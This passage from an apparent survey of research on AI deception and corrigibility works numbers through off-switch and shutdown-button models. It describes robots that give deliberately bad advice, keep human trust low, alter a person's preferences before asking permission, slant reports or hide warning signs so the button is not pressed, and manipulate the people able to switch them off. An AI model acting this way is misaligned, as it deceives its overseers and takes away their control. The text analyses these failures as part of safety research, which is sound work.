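The definition also settles whether the robot deceives the human when it hides incompatible versions from the software list. Suppose version 7 is available but incompatible, so the robot leaves it off the list. A human who treats the list as complete acts as though version 7 were unavailable. Had she seen that it was available, she might have picked it. The robot has therefore deceived her, even though she ends up with software that works. A human who knows that the robot hides incompatible versions would not pick version 7 even if she saw that it was available.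 By this definition, she has no belief about its availability, so the robot has not deceived her.

Withholding information from a person is not deception if she forms no false belief as a result. For example, the summary that names the better flag but omits the size of the difference leaves her with a true belief about which flag is better. A robot taking the midway path also only withholds its goal, but many viewers formed a false belief anyway.

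One weakness of the three conditions is that they don't require the robot to have caused the false belief. Suppose a robot truthfully reports that a shelf is sound to get approval to move it. The human approves because she wrongly thinks the shelf is empty, and the robot doesn't know about her mistake. All three conditions hold even though the robot has been honest.

Other papers define deception differently. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit the system, whether or not it intends this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires that the false belief be caused deliberately, and separates deception from nudging, which changes how a person's options are arranged. Steering is closer to nudging, since it can work on someone whose beliefs are all true. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) adds coercion,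 which changes a decision by threatening or imposing penalties.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of training an agent not to deceive. The first trains the agent as if its actions could not affect the other player's decision. This produced honest play in the war game but failed in a second game, where the agent could earn reward only by telling the other player which of three numbers to bet on. Because it was trained as if it had no influence, it learned nothing. The second method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a deception check in every possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both games, but checking every situation is feasible only in small games. When a human has an off switch, the first method removes the robot's reason to warn her about a plan along with its reason to mislead her.

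### Bad advice from a robot that wants her safe

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot that misleads a human for its own benefit. They set a table together in two rounds, and each would rather the other carried the plates. If the robot carries two plates in each round, it gets a reward of 2.4 and the human gets 4. If it brings one plate and then stops, she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot then gets 2.8 and she gets 2. This misleads a rational human who starts out very unsure whether carrying is easy for the robot, but not one who is already confident that it is.

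In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), the robot has no selfish motive. It and a human search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans first and advises her whether to wear heavy protective gear. Both want to finish quickly and keep her unhurt, so they share this payoff:

| | She wears the gear | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −61 | −110 |
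| No threat | −50 | −6 |

Her trust is the probability that she follows the robot's advice. It equals α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 each time the advice turns out right and β grows by 20 each time it turns out wrong. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what she does when she doesn't follow the advice. In the disuse model, she relies on her own judgement, and in the reverse psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

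Suppose she uses reverse psychology, her trust is one third, and the last site has a 90 per cent chance of a threat. Wearing the gear is worth −59.9 on average and going without is worth −99.6. If the robot recommends the gear, she wears it one time in three, which is worth −86.4. If it recommends going without, she wears it two times in three, which is worth −73.1. The robot therefore recommends going without, even though wearing the gear is better, because this advice raises the expected value by 13.2.

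Over several sites, the robot also has a reason to keep her trust low. It can direct someone who nearly always does the opposite of what it advises as easily as someone who nearly always obeys, and someone who follows half of its advice is the hardest to direct. From that midpoint, bad advice changes her trust faster than good advice does, because a failure counts twice as much as a success. In the disuse model the robot doesn't have this reason, because a distrustful human ignores it and it gains nothing by giving bad advice.

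Guo and colleagues give the robot a bonus whenever its advice turns out right and so builds trust. The bonus starts at about 30 at the first site and shrinks to 0.04 at the fifteenth. In the example, good advice turns out right 90 per cent of the time and bad advice 10 per cent, so good advice earns on average 0.8 of a bonus more than bad advice. At the first site that is about 24, which is more than the 13.2 the robot gains by giving bad advice. Good advice also builds trust for later sites, where the robot can then be honest, earn the bonus and see her follow its recommendation. At the last site, the bonus is almost zero and there are no later sites to build trust for, so the robot gives bad advice again.

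The failure in the last round depends on how the bonus shrinks. A bonus above 16.5 would make the robot honest even at a single site. But if she really does the opposite of what the robot recommends, an honest recommendation at a single site would leave her worse off, and there would be no later site to make up for the loss.

The simulations, with 10,000 runs for each setting, show what happens when the robot has the wrong model of her. These are the average results for a robot with accurate sensors and a human whose trust starts at one third:

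| What the robot expects if she distrusts it | What she does | Payoff without bonus | Payoff with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| The opposite | Uses her own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Her own judgement | Uses her own judgement | −711 | −713 |

The bonus lowers the payoff by 65 if the robot is right to expect reverse psychology, and raises it by 46 if the robot is wrong. If the human's trust starts at two thirds, the bonus makes hardly any difference when the robot is right. All the humans were simulated. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether people use it on robots.

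A follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), designs the bonus so that the total task payoff falls by no more than a chosen amount, ε. The designer gives each level of trust a score Φ, and the robot earns γΦ(next) − Φ(current) in each round, where γ is the discount factor. Over all the rounds, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total bonus depends only on trust at the start and end. Limiting how much the final score can vary therefore limits the loss in task payoff, but it also limits how much bad advice the bonus can prevent. If every honest policy would lower the task payoff by more than ε, the robot will still mislead her.

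The same reasoning applies when the advice is about an off switch. A robot that expects the human to do the opposite of what it recommends will recommend stopping its good plans and continuing its bad ones. If she reviews this advice, she will think the robot incompetent and trust it less, so she will keep doing the opposite. In the first row of the table, her trust falls from 0.33 to 0.22 without the bonus. The danger is that she later gives the robot another chance, follows its advice, and stops a good plan or continues a bad one.

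### Getting people to reveal their goals

A robot can also arrange a situation in which the human's next action will show what she wants. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) call this a critical decision point. To find one, the robot predicts what she would do next for each goal she might have, then adds up the differences between these predictions over all pairs of goals. It plans several moves ahead, weighing progress on the task against how much her next action will reveal.

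In the paper's kitchen example, a human and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the human knows which one. The robot starts with jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves her the steps that differ. If the ingredients could make either a salad or a stew, the robot finishes gathering them and lets her choose whether to put the kale in the bowl or the pan.

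The recipes took 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the human and robot needed 0.7 extra steps with this method, compared with 7.0 when the robot tried to learn as much as possible about the human's goal and 11.0 when it acted on its best guess. In two trials with a real robot arm and a researcher playing the human, the method took one extra step in one trial and three in the other, while the alternatives took seven to ten.

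The robot in the kitchen shares the human's payoff and gains by learning her goal earlier. It steers her without giving her a false belief, so it doesn't deceive her. This also suits a human who has an off switch, because the robot delays steps that would commit it to a wrong recipe until she has shown what she wants. But once the robot thinks it knows her goal, it has less to gain from asking her directly, as with the other sources of information described earlier. The method assumes that she acts rationally, never changes her mind and wants a dish on the robot's list. If her dish isn't on the list, the robot can only infer a wrong one from her choices.

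Ghose and colleagues used the same method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the two sides have opposite interests. The seeking robot shows itself so that the hider dodges towards a revealing spot, and then the seeker moves out of sight. The hider thinks it is safe and goes back to its planned route, which shows the seeker where it is heading. In tests with real robots, where a researcher steered the hider, the seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch it. It took 24 steps longer when it just chased the hider and 39 longer when it explored at random. By the formal definition, this seeker does deceive the hider, because the hider would have dodged again if it had known that the seeker was watching. A robot with its own aims could use the method to learn when an overseer is about to intervene.

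### Planning around what she will learn

The robots described so far treat the human's way of choosing as fixed, apart from her trust. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) let the robot plan around how her understanding changes with experience. They trained a neural network to predict these changes from people's actions, and included her current understanding in the state of the world that the robot plans over.

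In the user study, ten people used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four targets. The arm had a simulated tendency to drift, which they had to learn to correct. They practised alone in one condition, and in the other the arm carried out an average of their command and the robot's own. The robot's reward was lower when the person misunderstood how the arm moved, and when the arm's movement differed from the person's command. The robot therefore earns more reward when the person understands the arm and no longer needs its help, though this reward is not quite the same as the person's own payoff.

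The robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to the best possible ones with the teaching robot than without it (p = 0.001), but they didn't feel they had performed better or understood the arm better. The study could not measure their beliefs directly, but if the exaggeration made them overestimate the drift for a while, the robot deceived them by the formal definition, even though it was teaching them something true.

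Someone who understands how a robot arm moves can tell sooner when it is going wrong, so this kind of teaching should make her a better judge of when to stop it. But if she doesn't notice that her judgment has improved, she may still hesitate to overrule the robot.

In a simulation from the same paper, the human steers an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot knows which tray that is, and it is rewarded for getting the object there with little intervention, not for changing her mind. A robot that assumes her goal is fixed pushes against her for a while, then gives up and follows her commands. A robot that knows she can learn pushes harder at the start, because she will then adopt its choice and need less help.

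This works well because Tian and colleagues assume that the robot is better informed than the person. If its sensors were wrong about the trays, it would try just as hard to steer her toward a full one. The robot that gives up would let her correct the mistake, but the other might convince her that the full tray was right, and she would then see no reason to stop the arm.

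## An assistant that can change what the human wants

The arm that persuades someone to use a different tray changes her goal as well as her decision. The off-switch game fixes U, the value of the action to the human, in advance, so the robot can't change it. If the robot can change that value before she answers, her approval can be sincere and well informed and still result from the robot's influence.

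In the running example (+10 with probability 0.8, −10 with probability 0.2), waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 8, and persuading her about the facts can't improve on that. But suppose the robot can change her tastes, so that she values an action at +4 instead of −10. She then approves every time. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 by her new preferences, but only 6 by her old ones, the same as bypassing her. The robot will therefore change her tastes if it counts her new preferences, but not if it counts her old ones. The off-switch game gives no reason to choose one set over the other, because her preferences never change in that game.

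### A model in which rewards change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice explicit. The standard model of a robot that acts over many steps, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function. The paper adds the human's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates what the robot does, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the robot's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. Each reward function also assigns rewards to what happens while she is in a different cognitive state, much as a sober person can disapprove of what she does when drunk.

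In their main example, a robot decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it doesn't, he is his natural self. His ratings are:

| | Robot shows them | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the robot acts for ten steps. The totals depend on who does the rating:

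| Robot's policy | Natural Bob rates every step | Influenced Bob rates every step | Bob rates each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

No policy is best for both versions of Bob. If the robot adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Leaving him alone is worth 10H, so the robot converts him whenever it has at least three steps.

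An off switch would not protect Bob for long. In a new extension of the example, suppose the robot can ask his permission before each step or act without it. Natural Bob always refuses, so a robot that always asks gets 100 over ten steps. If the robot instead takes the first step without asking, it changes what Bob wants. He then sincerely approves all nine remaining requests, and the robot gets 800.

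### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the robot:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the robot does to natural Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Leaves him alone |
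| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the robot | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the robot may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have, none of which may rate the robot's policy below doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

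Final reward restricts the robot least. Even with a single step, converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone, because Bob does the rating after the conversion.

Initial reward seems to give the robot no reason to change the human's preferences, but it can lead the robot to keep them from changing. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the robot keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, the robot converts him back. The robot can also push someone away from the preferences it is serving. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. The robot talks him into it and keeps him at it, although he now rates every step at −10. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the robot.

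A myopic robot can't plan to change someone's preferences slowly, but it still chooses clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. A robot that plans further ahead avoids clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But planning further ahead also gives the robot a reason to influence people slowly. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other can't be undone. If her average real-time reward after the change can be higher than the best she could get without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her preferences.

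Privileged reward requires someone to know which preferences are the right ones, and Derek's case shows that an AI that serves those preferences can still lead a person away from them. The constrained objective prevents all influence, including the kind people want from a tutor or a therapist.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") allows influence that every version of the person would accept. The robot must also choose an option that can't be improved for one version without hurting another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. The robot may therefore encourage either career. In Bob's case only inaction passes the test, as will often happen when versions of a person disagree. The test also requires defining inaction, which is hard for a recommender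 system that has to show something.

Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob really is happier as a conspiracy theorist assumes that ratings from different versions of a person are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which someone's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and her changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves want the robot to do nothing. Over ten steps, though, influencing her until the last step scores 185 under the real-time objective and leaving her alone scores 50, only because the changed self gives higher ratings.

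Their strongest argument uses a robot personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. All the numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the robot to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only these numbers can do both. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate or supply information that the ratings leave out.

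### Steering what the robot learns

A robot can also influence the evidence from which it learns her preferences, without changing the preferences themselves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking is easier to do well in, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives a reward of 1.

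Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the payoff by 1 in either career. The child asks her and gets 9, whereas asking the father would have given it 1. Yet asking the father is better under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. The child gives up reward under both functions in order to adopt the easier one.

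Two conditions are meant to prevent this. Let h be the full history of what the robot does and sees, and let P(R | h) be the probability it then gives to reward function R. The learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the robot expects to end up with,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the robot merely finds out which environment it is in:

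P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a robot with an unriggable process never makes the kind of sacrifice the child makes. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin decides whether a robot plays white or black at chess, and the robot's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it swaps them, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the robot swaps the goals.

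Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a small grid with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move took off 0.1. A robot that asked nobody remained evenly split between the two careers. They compared it with a "counterfactual" robot, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The scores below take the mother's answer as correct:

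| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Its score | Counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
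| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The robot in the second row is the most relevant to the off switch. It expects 4.9 if it asks nobody, because half of its goal is still to be a banker. Asking would make its whole goal to be a doctor and leave it at most 0.7, so it avoids a question whose answer it already knows. The robot can gain by not hearing the answer because the answer sets its goal, whereas in the off-switch game a rational human's answer only reveals what the action is worth.

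The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling a robot to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written.

One drawback of this method is that designers must choose the imagined course of events, and this choice can decide the goal. In the grid, the mother's answer counts as right only because the default was to visit her. Designers must also define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify the learning process while the robot is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. But people who worry about shutdown usually want to be able to make such changes.

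### Why a fixed goal removes the incentive

In a correctly specified assistance game, the human's goal is fixed, and the payoff depends on that goal, not on what she says about it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if her answers affect the payoff only through what the robot does after hearing them, the robot can gain by making them more informative but not by making them more favourable.

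The result requires that her answers have no direct effect on the world or the reward, and that they carry information only about her goal. An off switch breaks the first requirement because her answer itself stops the action, so a robot could still gain by talking an unreliable human into an answer even though her goal was fixed.

A new example shows how a modelling error can bring back the incentive to influence the evidence. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the robot makes the final decision after asking the human. She answers a neutral question correctly 95 per cent of the time, but always says yes to a leading one. A robot that understands this expects 4.5 from the neutral question and 0 from the leading one, because it learns nothing from a yes she would have given anyway.

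Suppose the designers program the robot to conclude from any yes that the action is 95 per cent likely to be good, and the robot has learned that leading questions always get a yes. It calculates that the leading question is worth 9, so it asks that one, but she gets 0 on average. The learning process is now riggable, because the robot can raise its average belief that the action is good from 50 to 95 per cent by choosing how to ask.

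The robot can't plan to mislead itself if it uses the same probabilities to predict the human's answers and to interpret them. Its belief after any question, averaged over the answers it predicts, is then the same as its belief before. It can still mislead itself by accident if those probabilities are wrong.

Designers have to supply the rule for interpreting the human's answers, because the robot never observes her goal and so can't check the rule against it. The usual rule assumes that she is noisily rational, which may be a poor assumption if the robot has manipulated her. A wrong rule or a wrong starting belief can also make the robot dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even a robot with the right model might value information enough to interrogate her by force. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests letting the user replace the learning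 process itself, and designing the robot so that it has no reason to prevent this.

The goal may also change. One could treat the human's cognitive state as part of the world and define a single reward function over everything. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen an objective, but someone must still choose among the eight objectives. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The human and the robot can then learn, in a reasonable amount of computing time, to earn at least close to 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what they can learn if preferences may depend on earlier rounds, as they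 would if the robot could influence them.

### Whether an adviser can avoid shaping the answer

Stuart Armstrong, who also led the paper on learning, had argued two years earlier in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that the problem isn't only one of faulty design. He describes corrigibility as, roughly, helping the user and keeping the user in control. He imagines a valet whose ageing employer, a billionaire, wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. There are too many albums to go through, so the valet's selection will affect who gets what. A representative selection seems fair, but the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if coaxed a little. It isn't clear whether an honest valet should coax him.

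The case is harder if the billionaire wants to give to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animal suffering or the needs of his own community. Each would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, so whatever the valet teaches will shape what the billionaire wants.

Designers can forbid a machine to lie, threaten or slant evidence, but Armstrong thinks such rules are pointless if the machine can convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. The only real test would then be whether the person ends up with the values they ought to have. A machine that could apply that test would already have mostly worked out human values, and could simply pursue them. Armstrong still sees a use for weaker safeguards, which he writes would at best make manipulation a random walk instead of something the machine steers.

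Paul Christiano, whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that one can ask what the machine is trying to do. He objects if it is trying to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He can ask about its purpose and tell it to stop. A machine that wanted to continue would then have to ignore him or keep up an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Rohin Shah also looked at motives. He considered a machine corrigible if it stresses administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does so because those costs make charities easier for it to compare. Ideally, the machine would list the ways it could convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

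Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead. The valet, if asked about its purpose, could reply that it wants to let the billionaire "write your will to the best of your abilities". Armstrong also thought that Christiano's test helped little in the charity case, where the machine has to work out the person's preferences.

Wei Dai raised a case that Christiano's test would miss. An honest machine offers to explain the arguments for and against some value, but its grasp of moral philosophy is biased and it is very persuasive. The user questions it, gets truthful answers and adopts a mistaken value. Dai asked whether the machine should serve the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. Christiano chose the current user, and said that the machine should change his values only in the way he wants. Dai objected that many people have little idea how they want their values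 to change, and that small errors could add up. Christiano agreed that these were open problems but thought them less urgent.

Christiano's standard rules out the first step of Bob's conversion, because natural Bob doesn't want it. After that step, Bob wants more of the conversion, and a robot that defers to him has no reason to undo it. The standard therefore works only if the robot follows it from the start. Dai's honest machine might follow it throughout and still leave the user with no wish to press the switch.

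Later papers mostly accept that some influence is unavoidable. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot that adapts to a person's preferences changes that person's behaviour, which in turn changes their preferences. They cite evidence that people follow instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and change their answers to agree with a group of robots. This shows that robots can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting change in what people want.

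*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers manage how people's preferences develop, so that the changes meet criteria such as being free of manipulation and endorsed by those people on reflection. Someone still has to decide which changes meet these criteria, as with Bob and Diana. The paper also points out that asking people what they prefer is a problem, because their answers depend on how the options are described and on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price them. After choosing, people often come to value the option they picked more highly, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

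Sometimes a robot is unsure what the human wants because she has not decided. Even a neutral question can then help form the preference the robot was trying to discover.

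## A shutdown button with rules against manipulation

In the off-switch game, the robot leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants. Designers could instead try to build a robot that leaves a shutdown button alone whatever it believes about the human's goals. They would also have to stop it from influencing the human's decision about whether to press the button. The numerical examples below are new unless a source is named.

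Even a robot with a kind goal can have reason to manipulate the people who can switch it off. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a robot that is certain it should promote human welfare. Suppose it serves a million equally well-off people, and ten of them can switch it off. Even if manipulating those ten destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000, so the robot has reason to do it if it expects a shutdown to reduce welfare by more than that. Clark's argument applies only to robots that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected. Under the usual conditions of the off-switch game, the incentive reverses for a robot that is unsure of its goal.

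### What a corrigible robot has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five conditions for the payoff function of a robot with a shutdown button:

1. The robot shuts down if the human presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent her from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause her to press it.
4. It has reason to build other robots or programs only if they obey shutdown orders too.
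5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

They argue that uncertainty about goals is not enough to meet these conditions. Their example is a robot that must maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The designers' mistake is in the rule that tells the robot what to learn, and the robot is not uncertain about that rule.

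They also reject penalties for deception and manipulation. A robot that gains by changing what people believe will look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs this search, even if the search fails. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster because it burns bread.

### Paying the robot for shutdown

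Soares and colleagues study a three-step game in which the robot acts, the human decides whether to press the shutdown button, and the robot acts again. The robot's ordinary payoff function, which covers its task, may contain mistakes. A second payoff function rewards the robot for shutting down if the human presses the button, and the designers have to decide how large this reward should be.

Suppose the task is worth 10 to the robot, which sends her a report before starting. After a neutral report, she presses the button 30 per cent of the time. The robot can slant the report to reassure her, which lowers this to 10 per cent, or to alarm her, which raises it to 60 per cent. Slanting the report takes time, which reduces the task's value to 9.

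| Reward for shutting down | Neutral report | Reassuring report | Alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 12.6 |

The robot reassures her if the reward is below 5.5 and alarms her if it is above about 11.3. If slanting the report lowered the task's value by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.55 and about 10.1. A fixed reward can also become wrong later. If the robot learns that the task is worth 20, a reward of 10 is too low, and it goes back to reassuring her.

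Utility indifference, a method from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. If she presses the button, the robot receives its shutdown payoff plus a compensation that depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here U_N is the ordinary payoff and U_S is the shutdown payoff. The robot now expects E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not she presses the button. In the example, that is 10 after a neutral report and 9 after either slanted one, so the robot sends the neutral report. It still shuts down when she presses the button, because the compensation doesn't depend on what it does afterwards.

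### What compensation leaves in place

The robot can still gain by changing when the button is pressed, though no longer by changing how often. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the robot if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A robot that just watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, every toss without a press is heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

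The same thing happens when the robot influences a person. If π is her approval policy, here the chance that she leaves the button alone, and U is the value of the action by the robot's own payoff function, the compensated robot expects

E[πU] / E[π] = E[U] + Cov(π, U) / E[π]

The gain from influence came partly from more frequent approval and partly from directing approval to better actions. Compensation removes the first part and keeps the second. If U is correct, this gives the robot a reason to inform the human. In the running example (+10 with probability 0.8, −10 with probability 0.2), the robot expects 8.1 from a human who is right 70 per cent of the time and 10 from one who is always right. But it also expects 10 from a human who stops every bad action and 99 per cent of the good ones, even though she would get only 0.08 on average, compared with 8 if she were always right.

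A mistake in the payoff function does more damage. Suppose a plan is equally likely to end in a modest success, worth 2, or in a disaster that the faulty function scores at 20. If the human presses the button whenever a disaster is coming, the compensated robot expects 2. If it hides the warning signs so that she never presses, it expects 11. If it could make her press only before a success, it would expect 20. The robot therefore still has a reason to mislead her when a disaster is coming, which is when she needs the button.

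Compensation also encourages reckless gambles. Suppose one plan is worth 5 for certain, and another has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The robot can take the gamble and get someone to press the button if the gamble fails. It values this strategy at 100, even though the strategy will almost certainly end in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues warn that a robot that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts if it has bad luck, so that people press the button.

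The fourth condition fails too. Suppose a robot is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines obey the shutdown button. If this takes any effort, the robot won't do it, however much harm the machines could do after a shutdown, because the compensation makes up for whatever the robot loses when the button is pressed. By Soares and colleagues' Theorem 5, the robot chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button.

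Designers can use utility indifference with a robot that is certain about its goal, but they must define shutting down, which can be hard. For example, machinery that stops at once may endanger people nearby, and dismantling a half-finished building may take days.

A later version, causal indifference, removes some of these faults. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it as asking the robot to do well both in a world where something outside its control has pressed the button and in one where nothing has. In the coin example, this makes the arm useless, because the robot can no longer treat the absence of a press as a sign of heads. The robot also has a reason to make its machines obey, since it now plans for a shutdown. But it has no reason to tell the human anything that would help her decide. In one of Carey and Everitt's models, the robot scores higher on its task if it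 manipulates her, and a robot with either kind of indifference will manipulate her. She sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants, and her average payoff is −1/4, compared with 0 if the robot had shut down.

### Keeping her able to ask

Carey and Everitt propose a standard that covers the human's decision as well as the robot's response. A robot is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

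- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever she asks, including in situations where she would not normally ask.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she has observed, letting it continue would be worse for her on average.
- **Caution:** shutting it down always leaves her with an average payoff of at least zero.

The last condition stops the robot from making itself indispensable. Without this condition, a robot could arrange things so that switching it off would be a disaster, and a vigilant human would then have no reason to ask it to shut down.

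Carey and Everitt prove that she gets at least zero on average from any robot that meets all three conditions. She asks the robot to shut down whenever continuing would be worse, and it obeys, so she does at least as well as if it had always shut down. The caution condition ensures that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

The vigilance condition rules out many kinds of deception. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.3 and −10 otherwise, and the robot always says the action is good. Letting the robot continue after this message is worth −4 on average, so a vigilant human would ask for a shutdown. If she believes the message and doesn't ask for one, the robot has failed the condition.

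The robot may still keep a lot from her, because vigilance depends on what she has observed. Suppose it recommends the action whenever it is good and 3/7 of the time when it is bad, like the prosecutor who designs his own investigation. Half of the recommended actions are good, so following a recommendation is worth exactly 0, the same as shutting down. She can allow every recommended action and still count as vigilant. The robot meets all three conditions, but she gets 0 on average instead of the 3 she would get with full information. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious robot that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. This example shows that the claim is too strong, because the robot avoids shutdown in 3/7 of the cases where the action is bad and she would want a shutdown if she had full information.

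They acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. A robot might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the combined effect is good for them.

Requiring only good results would be a weaker standard. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down exactly when it should, but she has no control over it. If she came to want it to do as she said, she would be worse off than with no chatbot. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what prevents this, under any change in her preferences and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

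Their algorithm for building such a robot maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. But checking for vigilance and caution requires the human's true payoff function, and designers who had that could tell the robot to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as limits on irreversible actions and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits. Uncertainty about goals helps in one of their theorems, though it isn't part of the definition. The theorem is that, given a few further conditions, a robot that always shuts down when it should, but can't tell on its own when that is, must keep the human vigilant and obey her.

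### Ranking deference and truth above the task

Nayebi writes the rules into the payoff instead, as a weighted sum of five scores:

| Score | How the robot earns it | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
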